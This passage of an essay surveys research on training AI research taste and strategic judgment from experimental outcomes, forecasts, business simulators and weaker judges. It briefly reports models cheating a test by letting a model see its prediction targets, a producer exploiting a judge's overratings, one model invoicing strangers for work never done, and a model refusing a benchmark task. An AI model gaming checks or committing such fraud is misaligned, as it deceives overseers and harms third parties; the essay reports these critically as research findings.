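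Related work has found the same benefit from training on results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on leaderboards, which rank methods by their test scores, predicted winners at least as well as frontier models. The paper does not establish how much such predictions help a researcher choose ideas.

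Judges can also learn from results without retraining. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 records of experiments on building and running language models. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the gain from each of a set of new changes, such as a different learning rate or a new architecture, and compared the predicted ranking with the real one. Across five settings, the average correlation between the rankings (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.51 when the model relied on its general knowledge and 0.77 when it could also read records of earlier experiments in the same setting.

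In one of those settings, Wang and colleagues compared 13 models. The weakest model with the records (0.64) ranked the changes slightly better than the strongest without them (0.62). Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, but adding the records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. A judge's general ability mattered less than whether it had seen the results of similar ideas, which is evidence against the stronger reading of step 1, at least for experiments of this kind.

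### Rewarding ideas for their results

Using experiments as a training reward costs much more than using them as a test. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost for a model that proposes better ways to train other language models. A typical reinforcement learning run would have 100 updates, each with 32 starting situations and 8 proposals per situation, or 25,600 proposals. If testing each proposal took 45 hours on a modern AI chip, testing them all would take 1,152,000 hours and cost more than $16 million.

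Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, made the experiments small enough to run every idea. Their system turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. One of their two tasks was to improve how a small model learns mathematics. Over 40 rounds of reinforcement learning, the average score of the ideas rose from about 25 to 34 percent, but the best score in each round did not improve. The average remained below the existing method's 48 percent, partly because ideas whose code failed scored zero.

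The other task was to train a small language model as well as possible in 25 minutes. Si and colleagues found that the number of the producer's ideas that were versions of two simple changes to the training recipe rose from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 by the end. Complicated ideas failed to run more often, so the producer learned to avoid proposing them. Reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the average reward, but a scientist would accept a hundred failures for one important discovery.

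The same experiments worked better when used for evolutionary search, in which a model reads which earlier ideas succeeded and writes variations on them along with some new ideas. The model itself does not change. Within ten rounds, the search found a method that scored 69.4 percent on the mathematics task, slightly above the 68.8 percent scored by the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment. On the other task, the search cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

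Using measured results did not prevent cheating either. Several times during early development, models changed the small language model so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict, and Si and colleagues had to rewrite the test to prevent this. Experimental results are good evidence only about what the experiment measures, and a person has to make sure that it measures the right thing.

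Lin and colleagues avoided most of the expense by training on predicted results and checking some of the predictions. They ran 100 experiments and gave the records to GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which predicted the gain from each new proposal. The producer, Qwen3.8-27B, trained on those predictions, with a bonus for unusual kinds of change. Lin and colleagues stopped three times to test the proposals that GPT-6 Sol rated highest and add the real results to its records. In total, they ran 200 experiments while the producer wrote about 24,600 proposals. Collecting the data cost about $40,000.

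They then tested the producer's proposals by running real experiments on tasks it had not trained on. On conventional language models, its average proposal reduced the error in predicting text by 0.017 bits per byte, compared with 0.007 for GPT-6 Sol's. Before training, the producer's average proposal increased the error. Training also raised the reduction from the best of every four proposals, from 0.011 to 0.023, so it did more than make the producer's ideas safer. About 39 percent of the proposals still made results worse.

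The checks were essential. In a version without them, GPT-6 Sol kept its original 100 records throughout. Early in training, it picked the better of two proposals 72 percent of the time. By the end, this had fallen to 37 percent, worse than chance, because the producer had moved towards proposals that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, GPT-6 Sol predicted that one change to a training algorithm would help a family of small models, but the change hurt them. Without the checks, that change grew from 30 to 79 percent of the producer's proposals for those models, while with them it fell to 8 percent.

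This matters for step 3. GPT-6 Sol's predictions are a model's judgments, and the producer exploited their faults just as it might exploit a human evaluator's. But predictions, unlike priorities, can turn out to be false, and a few well-chosen experiments were enough to correct GPT-6 Sol's predictions.

A producer can also learn from a much wider range of research. In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) had AI agents turn 1,000 published papers into working experiments, in each of which a model tries to beat the paper's method on the same problem. They trained a small 8B model on these attempts, then had GPT-5.6 Sol carry out the model's ideas for ten papers it had not seen. The median score rose from 41 to 106, on a scale where 0 means an idea did as well as the paper's method and 100 is a reference level based on frontier models.

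Most of that improvement came when the small model learned to imitate 1,000 examples of other models' reasoning and ideas, which brought the median to 84. Rewarding the model for measured results added the last 22 points, but ten papers are too few to say how reliable that gain is.

These projects weaken one reason for step 3, that testing ideas costs too much. Two of the safety proposals in TASTE could together use up to $120,000 of computing, while Lin and colleagues paid about $200 per experiment and agents did the programming. But they kept costs low by using small models and short runs, and Si and colleagues warn that an idea that helps at that scale may not help at a larger one. A laboratory that wants to know whether its producer has good taste about large models would have to pay for some large experiments.

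### Progress per hour of computing

Good researchers also plan a series of experiments and change their minds as results come in. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill by how much computing power a researcher uses to reach a given score. It has eight new tasks in AI development, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, and allows 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt.

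The model being tested describes experiments and reads the results, but a fixed model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes all the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task with the same programmer and budget, and they could not use AI to design or interpret their experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

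A model's score is its compute multiplier:

multiplier = hours the expert needs to reach a score / hours the model needs to reach it

For example, if the expert finishes the 40 hours with a score that the model passed after 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are few tasks and results differ greatly between them. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, so its figure comes from seven. The comparison is demanding, though, because it sets the model's average over six attempts against the best human attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including computing, and an attempt by an expert cost $9,123.

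The best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months since December 2025, which means that models now reach an expert's result much sooner than they used to. Their final scores relative to the experts have improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose tasks that are easy to verify. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little random error, and researchers can check their progress on data similar to the final test data. On four tasks, they hid the scoring method from two models and told them only that a score existed. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.14 to 0.06 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. But we would expect a drop if part of the models' success came from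 having a clear number to improve.

The score also depends on the final product and doesn't show how well the researcher understood it. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between runs that differed only by chance, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, yet its multiplier was 1.68. A researcher who mistakes luck for progress can still score well if enough of their other choices are right. In work with no final score, the same habit would lead to false conclusions.

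The tasks also didn't call for much originality. Another model compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature and classified many as combinations of known methods, some as modifications of one, and none as containing a truly new component. The human experts' submissions didn't contain one either, so the lack of new components may be due more to the 40-hour tasks than to a weakness of the models.

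Opus 5 was tested on both TasteVal and TASTE. On the four TasteVal tasks with visible scores, it was about as efficient as the best human experts. On TASTE, its predictions of which of two proposals a researcher preferred were right 51 percent of the time, no better than chance. One model's results aren't enough to tell how closely the two abilities are related, and Opus 5.5 can't be used as a second comparison because it is newer than any model in TASTE.

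The difference may arise because Opus 5 is good at learning from results but poor at judging a project before there are any. Or it may judge projects reasonably well but have different priorities from the six researchers who supplied TASTE's answers. Its score of 62 percent when giving its own opinion instead of predicting theirs is weak evidence against the second explanation, but both figures are too uncertain to decide between the two. In either case, a developer who trained a model only on experiments like TasteVal's could get one that is very good at finding a better method but can't tell which projects researchers would consider worth funding.

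### Who chooses the problem?

Picking problems worth solving is the part of research taste that these outcomes measure least. Jaffe and Sherburn say that TasteVal leaves it out. Lin and colleagues decided in advance that their producer should reduce a model's prediction error. Lu and colleagues took each problem from a published paper whose main contribution was a method that improves a number. They excluded papers that were mainly theory, a new dataset, a new benchmark or a single finding. Some of the most valuable research is of those kinds, often because it shows other researchers that they had been measuring the wrong thing.

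Outcomes can be used to score the choice of a smaller problem within a larger one. When the task was to train a language model quickly, Si and colleagues let the producer decide whether to work on the architecture, the learning rate or something else, and a bad choice would lead to a worse result. The same could work at a larger scale if a laboratory cared about one measurable goal and had the resources to run several research programs to the end. But each increase in scale makes the experiment longer and more expensive, and somebody still has to choose the overall goal.

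Experimental results do not measure novelty either. Several of the ideas in Si and colleagues' experiments closely resembled papers from the previous three months. The producers had apparently thought of them independently, but a reward based on those results would have been the same if they had copied them. Of the outcomes in these studies, citations come closest to measuring whether a problem was important and a contribution new, and they depend on the opinions of other researchers.

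The premise behind step 3 is therefore too strong for research in which someone has set a measurable goal and small experiments are informative. In such research, results can train a producer to choose better experiments and can correct the model that predicts those results. Much of the daily work of improving AI systems is like this. The premise is more plausible for choices like the one between proposals A and C. Four months of work on A would show whether jailbreaks leave distinctive traces in a model. A safety researcher would then have to decide how much that finding matters, and the two researchers who disagreed about the proposals might well disagree about that too.

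## Can outcomes score strategic judgment?

In games, a system can learn to judge strategy from results alone. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself, starting from random moves and using no records of human play. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way.

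Each system uses one neural network that suggests moves and assigns each position a value *v*, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A search looks several moves ahead, compares the values of the positions it reaches, and picks a move. When the game ends, each position in it gets a label *z*, which is +1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. Training reduces the error (*z* − *v*)² and makes the network more likely to suggest the moves that the search favored. If the player to move wins 70 percent of games from one kind of position and loses the rest, the value with the lowest average error is 0.4.

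AlphaZero therefore still depends on an evaluator, but one that learned from game results. Its network learned to evaluate mid-game positions, which Leike concedes is hard, without a person labeling which ones looked promising.

Three conditions made this possible. The rules of Go are fixed and known, so the system can work out exactly what position a move leads to. The system can also play many games quickly, and AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in its first three days of training. Finally, the winner of each game is undisputed. Strategy outside games lacks at least one of these conditions.

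### Events that happen once

Forecasts can usually be checked against a clear result, but an election or a central bank meeting happens only once, and nobody knows the rules that produce the outcome. Developers can still train on many different events if they have a score that rewards honest probabilities. The Brier score is a common choice. For a yes-or-no event it is (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, a forecast of 70 percent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Forecasting 90 percent gives 0.25, and forecasting 100 percent gives 0.30. Exaggerating therefore worsens the expected score, and nobody has to assess the forecaster's reasoning to calculate the score.

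In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this score to train GLM-4.5-Air, a publicly available model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model forecast each event on about four different dates, so one result could score several forecasts. For each forecast, it searched an archive of news articles published by that date. On events from March to May 2026, its top answer was right 50.5 percent of the time, up from 41.6 percent before training. Its Brier score, summed over all possible answers, fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, only a little worse than the untrained model. The trained model both found better evidence and drew better probabilities from it.

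To get this result, the researchers had to leave out GRPO's rescaling step, which divides each reward's difference from the average by the spread of rewards. In forecasting, that spread depends on what happened. If a model's forecasts cluster around a correct 70 percent, its Brier scores vary less when the event happens than when it doesn't, so dividing by the spread gives extra weight to the cases where the event happened. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training would aim for about 84 percent instead of 70. When the researchers left the division in, the model's probabilities got worse but its top answer was right about as often, so checking only the top answers would have missed the problem.

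Smaller models can gain a lot from this kind of training. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions. On 265 test questions, it scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score, practically the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, at about a twentieth of the cost. Training questions are also plentiful. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on 52,000 open-ended questions and 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

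Time is a tighter limit. In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), the questions the researchers wrote for training resolved three to seven days after the forecast. Developers can avoid waiting by using events that have already happened, but only if the model hasn't been trained on the results. GLM-4.5-Air came out in July 2025 and the events used to train it to forecast ended in February 2026, so none of its forecasts could extend much more than half a year ahead. To train on five-year forecasts without waiting, a developer would need a model with no training data from the last five years.

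### Models against the best forecasters

Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from theirs. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets.

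Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison in *Not So Fast*, which points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. An earlier model's forecasts had also correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so some systems may be copying the market. Dominus (2026) calculated that by August 11, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had beaten the market price they were given, but the superforecasters were among those 527.

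The forecasting platform Metaculus compares models with professional forecasters. In the second quarter of 2025, its professionals led a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the lead was 0.26 points by the summer of 2026, a gap so small that it could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, but models have roughly caught up with the best people on questions that resolve within months.

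A strategist also needs to know what a decision would change. Companies often cut prices because demand is falling, so a forecaster could correctly predict low sales after a price cut even if the cut raises sales. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) separates ordinary forecasts from conditional ones (what will happen if the company cuts prices) and causal ones (what difference the cut will make). About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, and the experts Alexander talked to thought models were still behind the top superforecasters on them.

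Causal forecasts are hard to score because only one of the two futures being compared happens. The institute is addressing this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, play on from there many times, and compare the results with a model's forecast. This restores two of the conditions AlphaZero had, fixed rules and easy repetition, but only inside the game.

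### Simulated companies and real ones

Business simulators do the same for management. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), a model runs an invented software company for 500 simulated days. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the model's score is the cash the company has at the end. The model sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records and social media posts. Competitors respond to the company's improvements by raising what customers expect.

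| Player | Cash after its best run | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 runs |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 runs |

No model did as well as the simple rules, which fixed prices and concentrated on a few customer groups without using a language model. Chen and colleagues chose those rules by trying many settings in the simulator. A founder can't do that, so the comparison is better evidence that repetition helps than that the models are weak. In another simulator, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models run a vending machine for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs, and the best scores have been rising by about $822 a month.

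A simulator's weakness is that people invented its rules. A model trained in CEO-Bench would learn how its 26 customer groups behave, along with any mistakes its designers made about customers. CEO-Bench uses explicit formulas for nearly everything because its designers saw a flaw in earlier vending simulations, where a language model played the suppliers and could reward a manager for unrealistic promises. If another model decides how suppliers react, the simulator again contains an evaluator, which the player can learn to persuade.

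Real companies don't have this problem, but their early results can mislead. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models started five real businesses each. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business got $1,000. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, but it sold nothing and spent little on advertising. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of about $203 per business. Training on those results would teach a model to do nothing. The businesses with customers might have done better over a year, but 77 hours was too short to tell.

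Profit also isn't as clear a result as winning a game, because owners care how a company earns it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven models each got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One model, Qwen 3.8, invoiced strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Nobody paid, and the company voided the invoices. If the recipients had paid, a reward based on revenue would have encouraged fraud, and somebody would have had to notice the fraud and overrule the reward.

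Because business results are slow and hard to interpret, researchers often compare language models' judgments with those of experts. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) asked several language models to rank business models, 60 written by AI in one study and 60 from a competition in another. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but rankings that combined many evaluations tended to resemble those of human experts. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* uses data from a start-up accelerator and a competition, and reports that language models evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

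Combining evaluations makes a cheap judge more consistent, which is useful if the experts are right. But Doshi and colleagues measured agreement with experts and didn't test whether the highest-ranked businesses later succeeded. A developer who trained a strategist on such rankings would rely on all of step 3 of the argument.

### When experience makes a judge reliable

Psychologists have studied which experts deserve that trust. Gary Klein had spent years documenting the good intuitions of firefighters and nurses, while Daniel Kahneman was known for research on errors of judgment. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined their differences and found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that expert intuition is reliable when the environment is regular enough that visible cues predict what happens next, and when the expert has had long practice with quick and clear feedback.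 A fire commander sees within minutes whether a floor holds. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but the cues available to them predict prices very poorly. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a bad guide to whether these conditions are met.

Corporate strategy often meets neither condition. Major decisions are rare, their results take years to appear, and competitors learn from whatever worked last time. An executive with decades of experience may have seen the outcomes of only a few decisions like the one they now face.

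Philip Tetlock studied a similar group after noticing in the 1980s that respected Cold War analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the conflict was going (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Over the next two decades, he had 284 experts forecast political and economic events. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that on average they did only slightly better than guessing and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Specialists did no better than well-informed people from other fields.

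Tetlock's later tournaments, which began in 2011, gave a more hopeful result. Participants answered many precise questions that usually resolved within a year, and saw their scores. The best of them, the superforecasters, kept most of their lead in later years, which luck alone could not explain. So people can learn to judge political events when the feedback is frequent and precise. In Tetlock's earlier data, though, the experts' accuracy fell towards chance for events about five years away, and many strategies need at least that long.

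Even good forecasters can fail when the environment is changing quickly. Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI has since solved one. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that past patterns were a poor guide, although this one surprise is weak evidence by itself, since events with a 5 percent chance do happen.

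### How many decisions reveal skill?

Suppose one strategist's decisions succeed 60 percent of the time and another's succeed 50 percent of the time. That is a valuable difference, but it is hard to see through luck. After 20 decisions each, the weaker strategist would still be ahead about one time in five. The usual statistical standard allows a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where none exists and requires an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The number of independent decisions each strategist must make is then roughly:

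*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the two success rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the formula gives 385.

| Success rates | Decisions needed from each | Time at one decision a month |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 1.4 years |
| 70% and 50% | 91 | 7.6 years |
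| 60% and 50% | 385 | 32 years |
| 55% and 50% | 1,562 | 130 years |

AlphaGo Zero played 385 games in about 20 seconds. An executive who makes two major decisions a year would need more than 190 years to make that many, plus the time it takes to see the results of the last ones.

Outcomes are an even worse measure of judgment if we look only at the winners. If 1,000 people with no skill each make ten decisions that succeed half the time, about one of them will get all ten right. That person may write a book on strategy, and an AI developer might then use their opinions as training data.

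Measuring how much each decision gained, instead of whether it succeeded, can shorten the time needed to judge a strategist, because it usually provides more information. An investor, or a company that runs many copies of a model, can also save time by making hundreds of decisions at once. But decisions made in the same year aren't independent, because a boom or a recession affects nearly all of them. Reinforcement learning averages many noisy rewards, so it doesn't require an accurate score for any single strategist, but it still requires enough results for the luck to average out.

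CEO-Bench shows how much luck can affect outcomes. All three runs of each model used the same seed for the simulator's random events, yet GPT-5.6 Sol ended one with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Anyone who saw only one run would have badly overrated or underrated the model.

### Waiting for failure to show

Some AI researchers think this argument overstates the difficulty. If a company hires a bad head of marketing, it will eventually notice that new customers aren't coming, and if it hires a bad technical director, its website will stop working. People can notice these failures without any talent for marketing or software. On this view, people can judge most plans by their results, even if nobody can judge them in advance.

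The same idea could apply to an AI system that plans far ahead and wants a reward. Suppose an investor gives it $100,000 and promises a reward if the account reaches $1 billion. After withdrawing the money, the investor waits another year so that lawyers, accountants and the public can uncover any wrongdoing. The investor never has to judge a business plan. The system also wouldn't need training on thousands of billion-dollar companies. The engineers who sent people to the moon hadn't practiced on earlier moon landings, but used general abilities gained on shorter tasks.

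This reply is effective against the claim that only a capable judge can tell a good strategy from a bad one, but less effective as a training method. A company that notices it has no new customers knows that something went wrong, but the cause could be the marketing, the product or the economy. A plan that earned a modest profit may never look like a failure, even if a better one would have earned ten times as much. The moon landing shows that people can carry skills over from short tasks to long ones, but it doesn't show how well a model trained on one-week forecasts would do at ten-year plans.

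Scoring by outcomes also requires a result that arrives in time to be useful. A strategy memo may have one within months. AI developers already get some evidence about outcomes, for example when a user returns weeks later to complain, and they could collect more by having models ask how their advice worked out. Other work never produces such a result. Two years after a group publishes a research agenda for AI alignment, experts may still disagree about whether it was any good, and waiting longer may not help.

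### Results that are unsafe to wait for

For some strategies the result would be clear and might come soon enough, but a failure would be too harmful to risk. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, written by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team for colleagues, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. A new drug can be tested safely on cells in a dish, but the results may not predict what happens in a person. Giving the drug to patients tests that directly, but a patient may die.

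The note considers training an AI system to make money by rewarding it for the value of a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole company. Each successive reward is closer to what the developer wants but carries more financial and legal risk. An irresponsible company could still learn from several failures. Some alignment research doesn't allow this kind of trial and error. A laboratory can't test its plan for controlling a superintelligent system by releasing a misaligned one, observing the catastrophe and adjusting the plan. Its safer option is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but that brings back the reliance on human judgment that rewarding outcomes was meant to avoid.

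This problem is less serious if small failures resemble large ones. If systems grow more capable gradually and tend to fail in similar ways, laboratories can learn from mistakes that do little damage. One reader of the note was encouraged that AI progress has so far been fast but fairly continuous. The note's author considers it an open question whether lessons from today's models will hold for systems far beyond human ability. Nuclear deterrence poses the same difficulty, because comparing two policies might take 385 independent crises, far too many to risk.

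### Where a judge is still needed

Waiting for the results is enough to score strategic decisions that recur often and have clear results within days or months, such as setting prices, buying advertising or forecasting interest rates. A model can then learn from those scores. Simulation is enough where people know the rules well and can check them against reality. A shipping company can replay last year's orders with a different warehouse plan, because moving a warehouse doesn't change what most customers want to buy. Replaying last year's sales with different prices is much less safe, because competitors would have responded.

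Decisions such as whether to enter a new industry, which ten-year research program to choose or whether a powerful AI system is safe to release need a judge at the time they are made. The judge can still learn from outcomes, as AlphaZero's did. A forecaster with a good record can estimate the chance that a supplier will fail or a rival will cut its prices, and those estimates make it easier to assess a plan that depends on several such events. Somebody must still decide which events the plan depends on, how they combine and which risks are acceptable. Strategic decisions like these are so rare that there may never be enough results to show who does this well.

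## Can a weaker judge train a stronger producer?

When decisions are rare and their results are slow to arrive, a developer has to train on somebody's judgment. That judge can be much less capable than the producer and still be useful, because a slight tendency to prefer better work adds up over many choices. This is a reason to doubt the stronger reading of step 1, which requires the judge to be about as capable as the producer.

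### What a mediocre judge can add

Suppose a model writes several ideas on one question, and a judge scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. Let *r* be the correlation between the ideas' true quality and the judge's scores. If quality and score are jointly normal (roughly, both follow bell curves and one tends to rise in proportion to the other), the chance that the judge scores the better of two random ideas higher is:

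accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*) / π

An idea that scores one standard deviation above average is, on average, *r* standard deviations better than average. Keeping the top scorer of *n* ideas therefore improves quality by:

gain = *r* × (expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution)

For sixteen ideas, the expected maximum is about 1.77.

| Accuracy on pairs | Correlation *r* | Gain from the best of 16, in standard deviations |
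|---|---|---|
| 53% | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.77 |

An idea 0.55 standard deviations above average is better than about 71 percent of the model's ideas, and one at 1.32 is better than about 91 percent. On TASTE, Fable 5 matched the researchers' choices 60 percent of the time, and other researchers matched them 77 percent. Those figures measure agreement on pairs with a clear gap, so accuracy on ordinary pairs could well be lower. NIH rankings pick the more productive of two strong grants roughly 53 percent of the time.

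The formula depends on how well the judge's scores track quality, not on whether the judge could have written any of the ideas. But adding more ideas does little to make up for a weaker judge. The 60 percent judge would have to choose from more than 60,000 ideas to gain as much as the 77 percent judge gains from sixteen. Asking for more verdicts on each idea works much better, if the judge makes different mistakes each time. Averaging sixteen independent verdicts per idea would raise a 60 percent judge to about 79 percent.

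All of this assumes that the judge's errors are not systematic. Training changes what the producer writes, so if the producer happens to write something the judge consistently overrates, it will be trained to write more of it, and *r* will fall.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model can also become better than the teacher whose labels it learns from. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI, using a small model as a stand-in for people who supervise a more capable system. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

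PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 75 percent, and the same student trained on correct labels 90 percent, the PGR is 0.5.

With a GPT-2-level teacher, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and it recovered nearly 80 percent when Burns and colleagues also rewarded it for making confident predictions. They argue that this works because a large model has already learned much of what it needs for the task, so the teacher only has to show it which of its abilities to use. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) supports part of this with theory, deriving conditions under which the student's gain in accuracy roughly equals the amount by which it disagrees with its teacher.

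Results were much worse when the student had to learn which ChatGPT answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues tried three tasks, and this one is the closest to judging research. They concluded that simple training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models. They also warned that their students may have had an easier task than future models will. GPT-4 had read a lot of human writing about similar questions, while a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from. A future model may also be very good at imitating human mistakes, because it will have seen so many of them.

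In 2026 Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a stronger model with a weaker one (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The student had to predict which of two chat answers was better. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

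The agents' methods did not always work elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the second-best made coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, they found no significant improvement.

Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective score, which the agents could use to check their progress. The company acknowledges that most alignment problems are much less tidy. Calculating a PGR requires correct labels, and nobody has correct labels for which research projects are worth doing. Anthropic hopes that methods that work across many checkable tasks could help train models to evaluate fuzzier work, such as deciding the scope of a research project.

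Wen and colleagues also question how much research taste matters if agents can try enough different ideas. The selection formula suggests that this depends on an accurate score. Given 60,000 ideas, a perfect judge would pick one about 4.3 standard deviations above average, while the 60 percent judge's pick would be only about 1.3 above. The agents also didn't keep their ideas varied on their own. Without a different starting point for each agent, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

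In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether human taste would help automated researchers. They used ten problems that public benchmarks can score, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For seven of these, they collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers and started one run from each idea. These runs did about as well as 30 others in which the agents chose their own direction. Human guidance apparently adds little when a benchmark can quickly expose a bad choice, but somebody had already chosen the problems and benchmarks.

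### Giving the judge a rubric

A judge that is no more capable than the producer can still do better if it has information the producer lacks. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) took this information from published papers. A language model read each paper and wrote a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan to reach it. The producer, a version of Qwen3-30B, saw only the goal. The judge was a frozen copy of the same model that also saw the requirements, and the reward was the share of requirements the plan met.

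One goal was to improve the instructions that language models read before using software tools. The rubric's requirements included a fully automatic process, learning by trial and error, and a rule for when to stop revising. The goal specified automation, but the producer had to come up with the stopping rule itself. Plans also had to meet general guidelines on matters such as cost, ethics and overlooked flaws.

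Goel and colleagues then had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from before and after training for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70 percent of comparisons. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan 31 times and the original's twice. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

The experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better research outcomes, but nobody carried the plans out. On feasibility, the experts preferred the trained model's plans only 36 percent of the time. Goel and colleagues think the judge was poor at assessing cost and effort. They chose a version of the model from fairly early in training, because later versions kept scoring higher with the judge but not with a stronger model.

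The method helps with planning more than with choosing a problem. Goel and colleagues deliberately left judgments of novelty and value to the researchers who set the goals. Most of the judge's advantage comes from knowing how a finished project approached the problem, and nobody knows that about a new direction. A judge using a rubric taken from one successful paper may also penalize a better plan that takes a different approach.

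### Learning one researcher's taste

Since researchers weigh novelty and importance differently, a developer could train a separate producer for each researcher. Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *TIGER*, using 400 real requests for research ideas and 2,000 ideas that language models wrote in response. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas on a five-point scale from −2 to 2. Three language models, each playing the part of another researcher, also rated them. For each of the five raters, Gu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model and used it to train an 8-billion-parameter producer.

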